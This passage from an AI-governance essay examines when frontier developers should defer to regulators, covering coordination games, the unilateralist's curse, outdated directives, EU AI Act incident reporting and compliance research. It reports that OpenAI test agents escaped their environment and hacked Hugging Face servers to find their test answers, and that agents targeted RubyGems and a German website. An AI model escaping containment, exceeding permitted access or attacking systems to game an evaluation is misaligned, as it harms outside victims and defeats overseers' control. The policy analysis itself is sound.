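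Companies have a reason to resist disclosure. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative because it could help other developers go faster. This is a serious concern, since publishing such evidence in the name of safety could speed up a dangerous race. A regulator could read the evidence without publishing it, and could demand material that METR could only request. It would also need people who could interpret that material. METR's and Anthropic's researchers had looked at the same evidence, and both groups remained very unsure what it meant.

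## Competition between developers as a reason to defer

Even a developer that had no bias and judged risk as well as the regulator could have a reason to defer. How it ought to act depends partly on what its rivals will do, and a directive can change what they do. This is why Raz included coordination among the ways an authority can help people who are as well informed as it is.

### Two developers and a shortcut

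Two companies are about to launch similar models. Each can test its model fully or take a shortcut and launch early. Both correctly judge how dangerous the shortcut is. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for a company, counting its profits and any concern it has for the public.

| What the companies do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both test fully | 3 each | 3 each |
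| Both take the shortcut | 1 each | 1 each |
| Only one takes the shortcut | 4 for that company, 0 for the one that tests | 2 for that company, 0 for the one that tests |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by taking the shortcut, whatever the other does. The shortcut yields 4 instead of 3 if the rival tests, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival also takes the shortcut. Both therefore take it and get 1, although both would prefer to test and get 3. A regulator can prevent this with a penalty of 2 for taking the shortcut. The shortcut then yields 2 instead of 3 if the rival tests, and −1 instead of 0 if it doesn't. Both companies therefore test, neither pays the penalty, and each gets 3 instead of the 1 it got without the regulator.

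If the regulator caught every shortcut, the penalty alone would deter companies, and a duty to obey would not change what they did. But if it caught only 40% of shortcuts, the expected penalty would be 0.8, which is less than the 1 that a company gains from the shortcut. A company that considered the directive binding would still test. The duty therefore matters most for shortcuts that inspectors are likely to miss. It also puts a company at a disadvantage if its rival doesn't accept it, so a conscientious developer has a good reason to want inspections and penalties for everyone, including itself.

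In the assurance game, a company that takes the shortcut alone gets only 2, perhaps because its customers stop trusting it. Each company now does best by copying the other, so neither gains by switching alone, whether both test or both take the shortcut. With these numbers, a company should test if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to test. Two companies that would both prefer to test may still take the shortcut because each fears the other will. A public directive can get both to test without any penalty, as long as each trusts the other to follow it.

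A directive that works in this way doesn't show that the regulator has legitimate authority, since a newspaper editorial could have the same effect if everyone expected everyone else to act on it. Treating the directive as binding makes the effect more stable, because the companies can then rely on each other even if they think the regulator is wrong. If they treated it as advice, each would have to guess whether the other's engineers found it convincing, and a dispute about one test might push the estimate below 50%.

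It is hard to tell which game real developers are playing. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, and they asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories said "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone.

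Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). In the prisoner's dilemma, a company would keep going even if its rivals stopped, so if Anthropic meant what it wrote, its situation is closer to the assurance game. But a company in either game would gain by making this offer, because it might persuade a rival to stop.

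A developer that cares about the public can still be in the prisoner's dilemma. As Felstead points out, each developer may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should stay ahead of them. At most one of them can be right about being the most careful.

Companies sometimes slow down on their own. OpenAI paused training in July after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports a delay at Anthropic. In the essay Lotz covers, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues that competition can also reward caution. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more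 interested in the practice.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, such rewards would have to be worth more than 1 to change a company's choice. They are probably larger for publishing a policy, which recruits can read, than for running a thorough test that no outsider sees. Amodei himself accepts that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real", and he wants legislation that includes speed limits.

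### Five developers with the same dangerous ability

Even developers that cared only about the public would have a reason to share decisions. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use the term "unilateralist's curse" for a problem that arises when any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. If each member acts on an independent judgement, someone will take the step more often than is good for the group.

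Suppose five developers each have a model with the same dangerous ability, and a release by any one of them would do the harm. Each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases its model is 41%. With ten developers it is 65%, and with N developers and a probability p of error it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. No developer in this example is greedy or unusually careless, but the public's safety depends on the most optimistic one.

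Almost any shared decision rule reduces the danger. Bostrom and colleagues show that a group would do better even if its tallest member decided for everyone. The chance of a mistaken release would then be 10%, because only one judgement could cause it. The chance would be the same with a regulator no more accurate than any of the developers. A majority vote among the five would do better still, since at least three would have to make the same mistake.

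These figures assume that the developers make mistakes independently, but they may rely on the same benchmarks and miss the same danger. Suppose a flaw in a shared test has a 5% chance of misleading all five, and separate mistakes bring each developer's total chance of error to 10%. The chance that at least one releases is then about 28%. If they always make the same mistakes, that chance falls to 10%, and no rule for combining their judgements can improve on it.

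| Who decides | Independent mistakes | Partly shared mistakes | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer for itself | 41% | 28% | 10% |
| One developer, or an equally accurate regulator, for all | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A majority of the five developers | 0.9% | 5% | 10% |

When developers make the same mistakes, a different test is more useful than a common decision. If a release also needed approval from a regulator that had a 10% chance of error, independent of the developers' errors, the last figure in the top row would fall from 10% to 1%. A regulator that only reread the developers' results would add much less.

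The unilateralist's curse also affects vetoes. If three regulators could each block a release, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly blocking a safe model, together they would block about 27% of safe models. The argument therefore supports a single shared decision rather than as many vetoes as possible.

A developer could correct for the unilateralist's curse on its own by demanding stronger evidence the more rivals it has. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, each of four agents should act only if its estimate of the benefit exceeds zero by a standard deviation of its usual error. But this works well only if the others are equally strict, and a developer that isn't strict enough is the one most likely to release. Following a common directive is simpler, and it still lets developers "comply in action, defy in thought", in the paper's words.

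Some people think society gains more than it loses from those who act alone, as the title of *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* suggests. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most others with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They caution that people may remember such successes better than the failures. Ellsberg's example is also a poor guide for a developer, because he had to publish the secret documents to make his point, while a developer that disagrees with a regulator can usually publish its argument without releasing the model.

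### Whether developers could agree among themselves

A shared decision doesn't always need a regulator. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its dangers. Their moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work. But those scientists weren't selling competing products, and companies that agree with their competitors to hold products back risk violating American antitrust law.

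Felstead explains that courts ordinarily condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for them. Even if a court did consider the reasons, it might not accept safety as one. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A company runs little legal risk if it decides on its own to pause, but much more if it joins a formal pact. The features that would make a pact work, such as verification and consequences for breaking it, would also help to prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement.

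The issue reached court in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on the 12th, proposed that developers in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei recognised the antitrust problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly supported his proposals the same day. OpenAI's Sam Altman added that the company did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting.

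On 18 September four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies agreed to slow progress, which would make the subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They also cite the July statement as an early sign of coordination (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They object to a private agreement, which they say would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

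The plaintiffs and Amodei therefore disagree less than one might expect, since both would accept limits set by the government. Felstead thinks a statute requiring developers to stop at specified danger levels would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring. A legally binding directive can give developers this protection, but a voluntary request probably gives them less because each company still has to choose to take part.

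Altman is right about work that a company can do alone, such as testing its own models more thoroughly. In the assurance game, it might even be enough for each company to announce that it will test if the others do, although the plaintiffs treat similar public exchanges as evidence of a conspiracy. In the prisoner's dilemma, an announcement isn't enough, because a company would still gain by breaking its word.

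Critics also doubt that the industry should have an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one a ruse. Amodei had compared the outside evaluators Anthropic was inviting in to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators can still embarrass a company by reporting a shortcut, but in the prisoner's dilemma this would deter the company only if the embarrassment hurt it more than the shortcut helped. An authority with the power to punish every company would be a more reliable deterrent.

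### Rivals beyond the regulator's reach

Coordination by directive works only if the directive binds the companies that could undo it. In the example of the curse, suppose the regulator decides for three of the five developers and is as accurate as each of them. Three independent judgements remain, the regulator's and those of the other two developers, so the chance of a mistaken release is 27%. That is lower than the 41% when all five developers decide for themselves, but much higher than the 10% if the regulator decided for all five. If the developers were in five countries and each obeyed a different national regulator, the chance would be 41% again. Bostrom and colleagues make the same point about national laws, noting that the most optimistic country is the most likely to allow a dangerous step.

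Uneven enforcement has different effects in the two games. Suppose only one company faces the penalty and therefore tests. In the prisoner's dilemma, its rival takes the shortcut and gets 4, while the company that obeyed gets 0. In the assurance game, a rival that knows the other company will test does best by testing too. An order to one company can therefore make an unregulated competitor more careful, but only if the competitor would gain nothing by taking the shortcut alone.

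American developers and officials worry most about China. Axios reports that they fear slowing down alone would give up the lead to Chinese developers, whose open-weight models are catching up. Nobody can withdraw weights once they are published, so a single optimistic developer could do permanent damage.

How much competition from foreign rivals weakens a directive depends on what the directive requires and for how long. If the rivals are several months behind, a sixty-day hold will end before they catch up, but a two-year halt will not. A duty to report incidents hardly slows a company. The prospect that a rival will release a dangerous model next year also doesn't justify releasing one now, since people would have a year less to prepare for it.

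### When only one company has to stop

The June 2026 order applied only to Anthropic, while its competitors kept selling their models. Anthropic had no assurance from the order that they would be more careful, so the argument from coordination gave it almost no reason to obey.

Still, an order to one company is even-handed if only that company's model is dangerous. Officials said Mythos was ahead of every other model on the market. If so, Anthropic's rivals had nothing comparable to withhold, and any duty to obey had to rest on something other than coordination, such as the government's access to intelligence or its democratic mandate. Anthropic said other models could produce the same exploit, in which case attackers could use those models and the order protected very few people from that exploit.

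A developer can't ignore an order just because it was the first to receive one, since a regulator has to start with someone. A police officer can likewise stop one speeding driver without stopping all the others first. This justification weakens if the regulator knows that a rival's model poses the same danger and leaves it alone for months. The company that obeyed then loses customers to its rival without making the public much safer, and it can reasonably suspect that the regulator has another motive.

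A rival's recklessness would not cancel the company's own duty not to endanger strangers. The company would lose only the reasons to obey that depended on others obeying too. Without those reasons, it should normally comply for a short time and press the regulator to treat similar models alike. In June, Anthropic could fairly have asked the Commerce Department to repeat its comparison with GPT-5.5, and then either restrict that model too or explain why the same exploit was more dangerous when it came from Fable 5.

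## What fast-changing risk does to a regulator's authority

The danger, and everyone's ability to detect it, can change within months, though the comparisons so far have treated both as fixed. A directive stays as the regulator wrote it, so it can satisfy Raz's normal justification thesis when the regulator issues it and fail it a year later.

One outdated directive doesn't end a regulator's authority, because the thesis covers a range of decisions. A regulator that usually updates its directives promptly may still be worth following overall, including on the few it hasn't yet updated, but one that never updates them will gradually lose its authority.

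### How a directive goes out of date

Suppose a regulator tells every developer to give each new model a written exam in virology. If the model scores above 60%, the developer must install a filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses.

The models' abilities may change first. If next year's models can also run laboratory robots, one that scores only 55% might still help an amateur grow a virus, and the directive would allow its release without a filter. New abilities can also make the directive pointless, because a filter on one company's product protects hardly anyone once attackers can download a free model that scores 80%.

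Or the models may stay the same while scientists learn more about the danger. They might find that amateurs fail because they can't keep cells alive, and that a model's exam knowledge hardly helps them. The 60% limit was reasonable given what people believed at the time, but it would now block many students' questions for little benefit. If scientists instead found that amateurs could succeed with help from a model that scores 40%, the limit would be too lax.

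The filter may also stop working, for example because attackers learn to split a forbidden question into several innocent ones. If someone invents a better filter, the directive makes developers keep the worse one. In November 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). If the reports are right, a directive that relies on monitoring will protect the public less with each new model.

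Regulators need a new test when AI systems gain new abilities, a new limit when there is new evidence about the danger, and a new filter when a safeguard breaks. A regulator that can make one of these changes quickly may be slow to make the others.

### When the regulator's test gets worse

In the earlier example, 20 of 100 models were unsafe, the regulator's test caught 75% of the unsafe ones, and following the regulator yielded 1.4 per model. If the models change so that the test catches only a share q of the unsafe ones, and everything else stays the same, following the regulator yields 6.4 − 20(1 − q) per model.

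| Share of unsafe models the test catches | Average result per model |
|---|---|
| 75% | 1.4 |
| 68% | 0, the same as withholding every model |
| 50% | −3.6 |
| 25% | −8.6 |
| 8% | −12, the same as the biased developer |

If the test catches less than 68% of unsafe models, the public would be better off if nobody released anything. But the biased developer, which releases every model, does better than the regulator only if the test catches less than 8%. Between 8% and 68%, the directive is bad enough to need replacing, but the biased developer's own judgement is still worse.

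When the test caught 75%, a developer unsure of its own bias did better by obeying if it put the chance that it was biased above about 11%. That threshold rises only to 16% when the test catches 50%, and to 32% when it catches 25%. The regulator's test can therefore get much worse before a developer with reasonable doubts about itself should stop obeying.

A falling catch rate is also a strange reason to disobey, because it means the regulator is missing dangers. A developer that knows this can hold back more models than the regulator requires. It has a reason to disobey only when the regulator flags too many safe models. With the catch rate back at 75%, following the regulator yields less than 0 once the regulator wrongly flags more than 37.5% of safe models. Even if it flagged all of them, the result would be −5, still better than −12. The illustration leaves out any further damage from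 withholding safe models, such as attacks they could have helped stop.

Some outdated directives become clearly mistaken, such as one that requires a filter its maker has withdrawn. The developer can't comply, so it should ask the regulator to replace the directive and meanwhile use something at least as safe.

### Why regulators fall behind

The legal scholar Gary Marchant and others call the lag between innovation and regulation the pacing problem. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) argues that AI makes it worse than usual, because lawmakers find it hard to write technical controls into statutes. Governments therefore turn to outside bodies that write technical standards. Industry has a large role in those bodies, so private experts end up making choices about values that voters should control. The article is itself an example of the lag. The first version came out in December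 2019, a few months after OpenAI's GPT-2, and a law journal published the final one several generations of models later.

The European Union had a similar experience. It proposed its AI Act, modelled on product safety law, in 2021. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and legislators hurriedly added duties for general-purpose models before adopting the Act in 2024. The Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2026.

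Regulating earlier is only a partial answer. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that society can easily change a technology while it is new but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example is an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

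Collingridge's dilemma makes it hard for a regulator to meet Raz's test at any stage. An early directive may address the wrong risk. A later one may rest on good evidence, but by then developers may have published the weights of dangerous models. Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct. On this advice, an uncertain regulator should prefer a sixty-day hold to a permanent ban, and should worry more about permitting an irreversible release than about delaying a harmless one.

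### Why speed can also be a reason to defer

Fast change affects developers too. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with reduced safeguards and supposedly without an internet connection. According to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, the models began to break out around 9 July by exploiting an unknown flaw in the test environment. They worked out that the answers to their test might be on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and attacked it between 11 and 13 July with tens of thousands of automated actions. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. OpenAI didn't find evidence of the escape until 18 or 19 July.

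OpenAI, which had built the models, took about nine days to notice the escape. Hugging Face knew about the attack for at least five of those days, while OpenAI did not. In the illustration, the unbiased developer's test catches 90% of unsafe models. If new abilities in the models reduced that to less than 71%, while the regulator's test still caught 75%, even an unbiased developer would do better by following the regulator. This might happen if the regulator had seen a new kind of attack in reports from other companies.

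When harm accumulates quickly, checking an order before obeying it also allows more damage. Suppose a regulator orders a model offline because it believes attackers are using the model, and the developer needs ten days to check. Each day offline costs the company and its users $5 million. If the regulator is right, each day online causes $50 million of damage. The developer should therefore obey while it checks if there is more than a 10% chance that the regulator is right. If the attack did only $10 million of damage a day, the threshold would be 50%.

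Fast attacks also leave less time to correct a mistake. A developer that delays complying with a necessary order can't recover what an attacker steals in the meantime, whereas a regulator can lift a needless order the following week.

As with the June letter, this argument supports quick obedience more than lasting obedience, because after ten days the developer has finished checking. It also depends on the regulator knowing something the developer doesn't. If officials learn about an emergency only from the developer, they have little to add in the first hours, unless they can combine its report with reports from others.

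### Computing power as a measure of danger

Regulators need to decide which models their directives cover, and many decide by the amount of computation used in training. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities associated with systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can estimate this number before training begins, and officials can check it against the company's hardware. Larger training runs have also tended to produce more capable models. But computation is only a proxy for danger, and the relationship between them changes over time.

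The threshold now covers too many models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's code of practice had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. In a statement published with the chapter, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, most of them no longer among the most advanced. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures of capability and give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

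The threshold also misses some models. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could stay just under 10²⁵ operations and match a model that had needed nearly 10²⁶ about 27 months earlier.

The EU's threshold can also miss specialised models. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of that threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it meets many of the criteria that the Act associates with systemic risk. But the Act applies those criteria only to models with "significant generality", and it is unclear whether a model that works with proteins instead of human language has enough. President Biden's 2023 executive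 order on AI, which President Trump revoked, addressed this gap with a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

The Act's definition of "high-impact capabilities" also updates itself, because it covers capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This keeps up with progress, but a model doesn't become less dangerous when a better one appears. A model that could help someone make a virus in 2026 could still do so in 2028, when it might no longer be among the most advanced. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out the opposite problem, that a model with nearly perfect safeguards would count as a systemic risk if being among the most advanced were enough. The paper therefore reads the Act as requiring a real systemic risk as well as advanced capabilities.

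How much these errors matter depends on what the threshold triggers. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) describes a register of frontier models that she and two colleagues proposed in 2023. They set the initial threshold just above the largest model then available, and expected it to move. Officials and outside scientists already had some understanding of what models below the threshold could do, but not of what models above it could do. Developers of models above the threshold would therefore have to give the government confidential details of each model's training, tests and known risks, but would not have to pass any test.

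A developer could reasonably follow such a rule even if it was sure that its model was harmless, because a needless disclosure is a small burden. It would have much less reason to obey the same threshold if crossing it triggered a year's delay. A developer that thinks its model has been wrongly classified should contest the classification rather than quietly treat itself as exempt. If every company decided for itself whether the rule applied, the regulator would never see the models whose developers had misjudged them.

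### What counts as a "serious incident"

The EU AI Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an "AI system" that leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

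The definition fits models badly. Under the Act, a model is a component of a system, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes the Act's statement that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own". A company could therefore argue that an escaped model is not a system. The natural reply is that a model running with software tools in a test environment already forms a system.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so this exclusion might cover it. Yet a company is most likely to test a model's dangerous abilities, with its safeguards off, before releasing it.

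The definition also requires that harm has already happened. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* contrasts this with the rest of the law, which is mostly about risk. If a model escapes to the internet but damages nothing, the company may not tell the regulator, even though the next escape could be much worse.

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, think the definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover it, because nobody died and the harm to property may not have been serious. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, conclude that OpenAI did have to report it, but that future incidents may not have to be reported. The Commission says serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. It is investigating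 both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, Euronews reports in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, though Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office found the disclosure insufficient. The company filed no formal report about an earlier incident. In September, independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software library, in May and had tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the library for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the rest. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that the company may be reading its duty to report narrowly. News accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported that its agents had taken over a German website in May. Euractiv writes that it didn't,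 but a Commission spokesman said that it did, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

The code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, is more up to date than the Act. It gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights. The five days start when the company learns that its model was involved. If OpenAI learned this when it found evidence of the escape, it had until 23 or 24 July to report, at least ten days after the attack ended. The code also asks for information about near misses, but only in reports on actual incidents. Where the code's glossary conflicts with the Act's definitions, the Act's definitions take priority, so a company could argue that it had promised nothing more than the Act requires.

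A developer that used this argument might be right about the law. On the democratic view, legislators wrote the definition, and officials can't enlarge it by publishing guidance. But the developer's duty to the public doesn't depend on the definition. Regulators can't warn other companies about a new kind of escape if nobody reports it to them. Reporting takes little effort, and the Commission says that it is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A developer should therefore report an incident when it is unclear whether an outdated reporting rule covers it.

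### Designs that keep directives current

Regulators can also make directives easier to change. The designs below differ in who makes the change, which affects how much expertise goes into it, whether developers can predict it and whether voters have any control over it.

| Design | What can change quickly | Who changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based rule | The tests and safeguards that a developer uses | The developer |
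| Expiry date or review trigger | The whole rule, but only at set times or after set events | The legislature or agency |
| Temporary emergency order | Whether one model stays available | An official |
| Close supervision | Instructions to one company | Officials who work with that company |
| Licensed private regulators | Tests, monitoring tools and detailed rules | A private body with a government licence |

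An outcome-based rule sets a result and leaves the method to the developer. For example, it might require that amateurs with access to the model be no more likely to succeed in making a virus than amateurs without it. Because the rule doesn't require a particular filter, developers can replace a broken one the same day. Legislators also decide how much danger to accept, which is the question that most concerns voters.

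Regulators can't easily check whether a developer has met an outcome-based rule. A government can count fraudulent payments, but it can't wait for epidemics and count those, so it has to rely on tests, and somebody has to decide which tests are good enough. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers now make many of these decisions, including what "safe" means and when to stop testing, without having to disclose them as decisions. She proposes a public list of such choices, so that officials can see what each company decided. Without something like this, an outcome-based rule keeps the developer's expertise but gives the developer much of the control that the legislature seemed to have. A company also may not know whether its tests will satisfy the regulator until it has run them.

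Expiry dates and regular reviews are more predictable. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter suggested reviewing it about every two years, with immediate emergency updates only in very rare cases. Two years is a long time for a technical threshold, since at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the computation needed for a given performance would fall to an eighth over that time. A rule can require an earlier review whenever certain events occur, such as testers breaking a required safeguard or a model passing every test in the rule, but somebody has to notice them. The same experts complained that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier, and they recommended a unit for this.

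An expiry date can also leave no rule in force if nobody agrees on a new one. In the illustration, the result is −3.6 with a test that catches half of the unsafe models, but −12 if the rule lapses and biased developers release everything. Companies that disliked the rule could make it lapse just by delaying its replacement. A general safety rule should therefore have a review date but stay in force until the legislature or agency replaces it. Expiry suits an order against a single company better, because officials should have to justify keeping its model offline.

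Temporary emergency orders apply this idea to urgent dangers. If such orders lapsed after seven days, officials would have had to justify June's eighteen-day order twice more. They could act on weak evidence in the first week, when checking is hardest, but would need better evidence for each renewal. Without that requirement, they could simply keep renewing the order.

Hadfield's register would make emergency orders take effect faster. Commercial customers would have to check that a model was registered, perhaps each time their software used it, so suspending the registration would quickly stop them from using it. But faster suspension also makes mistakes more damaging. Covino and colleagues report that restrictions on leading companies' models hampered Hugging Face's defence in July. An official who suspended several models during an attack might deprive its victims of tools they need to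 defend themselves, so an emergency order should allow exceptions for defenders. Emergency orders are also the least predictable of these designs, and voters can judge them only afterwards.

Under close supervision, officials work with a company continuously and have powers to obtain information and wide discretion over how to act on it. Bank supervisors already work this way. Wills, in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, accepts that supervisors may have limited accountability. He would allow supervision only if no other kind of regulation can do the job, the aim is important enough to justify the risks of official discretion, and supervision could achieve that aim. He thinks supervision of frontier AI developers meets these conditions. Martino Lena mentions a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside the companies.

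A supervisor who sees test results as they arrive can respond to new abilities, new evidence and broken safeguards without waiting for a new rule. Supervision is therefore probably the best design for keeping a regulator's knowledge ahead of its written rules. But a company can't easily predict what its supervisor will ask for, and it may be unsure whether a remark in a meeting is an order. Supervisors who spend years with the same engineers may also come to share their view of the risks. Written instructions, regular rotation of staff and a right of appeal would reduce these problems but would slow supervision somewhat.

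Hadfield and Clark propose that governments set the outcomes, license private companies that can achieve them as regulators, and audit the results. Developers would have to buy regulation from one of these companies, whereas joining Ball's scheme is optional. Hadfield and Clark expect competition among regulators to produce better monitoring technology than governments would build, such as AI systems that automatically check a company's records. If regulators had to announce new rules in advance, developers would have more warning of changes than they would if an official could change the rules at their discretion.

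Voters would keep control of the aims only if the government could tell whether a private regulator was achieving them. The government could compare regulators' results on fraud, but it would have almost no results to compare on epidemics, and developers might choose the most lenient regulator, as in Ball's scheme. Clark also works for Anthropic, which would be one of the private regulators' customers. Licensed private regulators therefore seem most useful for frequent, measurable harms. Public supervision looks safer for possible catastrophes, as long as legislators specify the dangers it must prevent and a court can review the supervisors' orders.

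## What makes firms comply, and whether compliance makes them safer

Even a well-designed directive achieves little unless developers comply with it and complying makes them safer. A developer could file every report the law requires and still release a dangerous model. Research on why people and firms comply therefore doesn't show whether compliance reduces harm, and far fewer studies have measured harm.

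### Obeying an authority that seems fair

The psychologist Tom Tyler offers the best-known explanation of obedience that doesn't rely on fear of punishment. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about everyday offences such as speeding, littering and shoplifting, and spoke to about half of them again a year later. People who thought the police and courts were legitimate said they broke the law less often. Views of legitimacy depended heavily on procedural justice, meaning whether officials let people give their side, apply the rules neutrally and treat everyone with respect.

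If Tyler's theory also holds for companies, an order issued without a hearing or clear reasons, such as the letter of 12 June, could make developers less willing to obey the next one.

Walters and Bolger combined 64 studies of the theory in 2019. The participants were people such as drivers, students, prisoners and taxpayers, not companies. The average correlation between seeing an authority as fair and seeing it as legitimate was 0.47, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But compliance had a correlation of only 0.14 with belief in legitimacy and 0.10 with fairness. Squared, these figures mean that belief in legitimacy accounts for about 2% of the differences in compliance, and fairness for about 1%. People who find the police fair tend to think they should obey them, but are only slightly more likely to do so.

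Even these weak correlations may not be causal. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020), Nagin and Telep repeat their 2017 objection that nobody has shown that treating people more fairly makes them obey the law more. For example, a strict upbringing might lead someone both to respect the police and to drive slowly. Nagin and Telep think people form their views of authority over a lifetime, through family, community and history, so a few polite encounters may change very little. Tyler replied in 2017 that experiments in other settings gave enough evidence to go ahead with police reform, according to a summary in *Recent publications on procedural fairness* (2017).

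*Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) has since provided stronger evidence, from a randomised trial in high-crime areas of several American cities. Officers with intensive training in procedural justice were less disrespectful and made fewer arrests, and crime fell. Fair treatment can therefore have effects, though perhaps not for the reason Tyler gives. *Procedural justice and forensic mental health* describes a review of 28 studies of fairer policing. The odds that people complied and cooperated were 62% higher. The estimated effect on belief in legitimacy was almost as large but too uncertain to be statistically significant, so Tyler's explanation could still be right.

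### What moved nursing home managers

Much less is known about companies. *Stimulating Regulatory Compliance and Ethical Behavior of Organizations* (Ishwardat, 2024) repeats a 1998 remark that the question of why firms comply is the most important in regulation and probably the one researchers know least about.

Some of the best evidence comes from Australian nursing homes. In 1987 the national government took over inspecting them and set 31 standards on matters such as residents' health care, privacy and safety. At least two inspectors, one of them a trained nurse, spent an average of six and a half hours in each home and rated it on every standard. The criminologists John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai studied 410 homes, interviewed their directors, and compared the ratings with those from a second inspection, usually 18 to 20 months later.

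In *Trust and Compliance*, Braithwaite (1994) found that nursing homes improved more when their managers felt that inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. This counts against the worry that managers would take advantage of inspectors who trusted them. But inspectors were also warier of homes that seemed likely to get worse, so they may have trusted some managers partly because their homes already had good prospects.

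Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, then tested Tyler's theory on the homes. In the 192 homes with enough data, the director's overall view of the inspectors' fairness did not predict improvement, but one part of it, the director's sense of having had some influence over the process, did. Homes whose inspectors scored one standard deviation higher for using praise also went on to meet about 1.5 more of the 31 standards.

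When independent inspectors rated the same 50 homes, their scores agreed almost perfectly. This makes it less likely that managers with more influence had talked the inspectors into better ratings.

Braithwaite and Makkai, in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, found some evidence that directors complied more if they expected inspectors to catch violations, but no evidence that the likelihood or severity of punishment made a difference. The available penalties included a $2,000 fine and the loss of government funding, so the result may not apply to an AI company facing a fine of 3% of its worldwide turnover.

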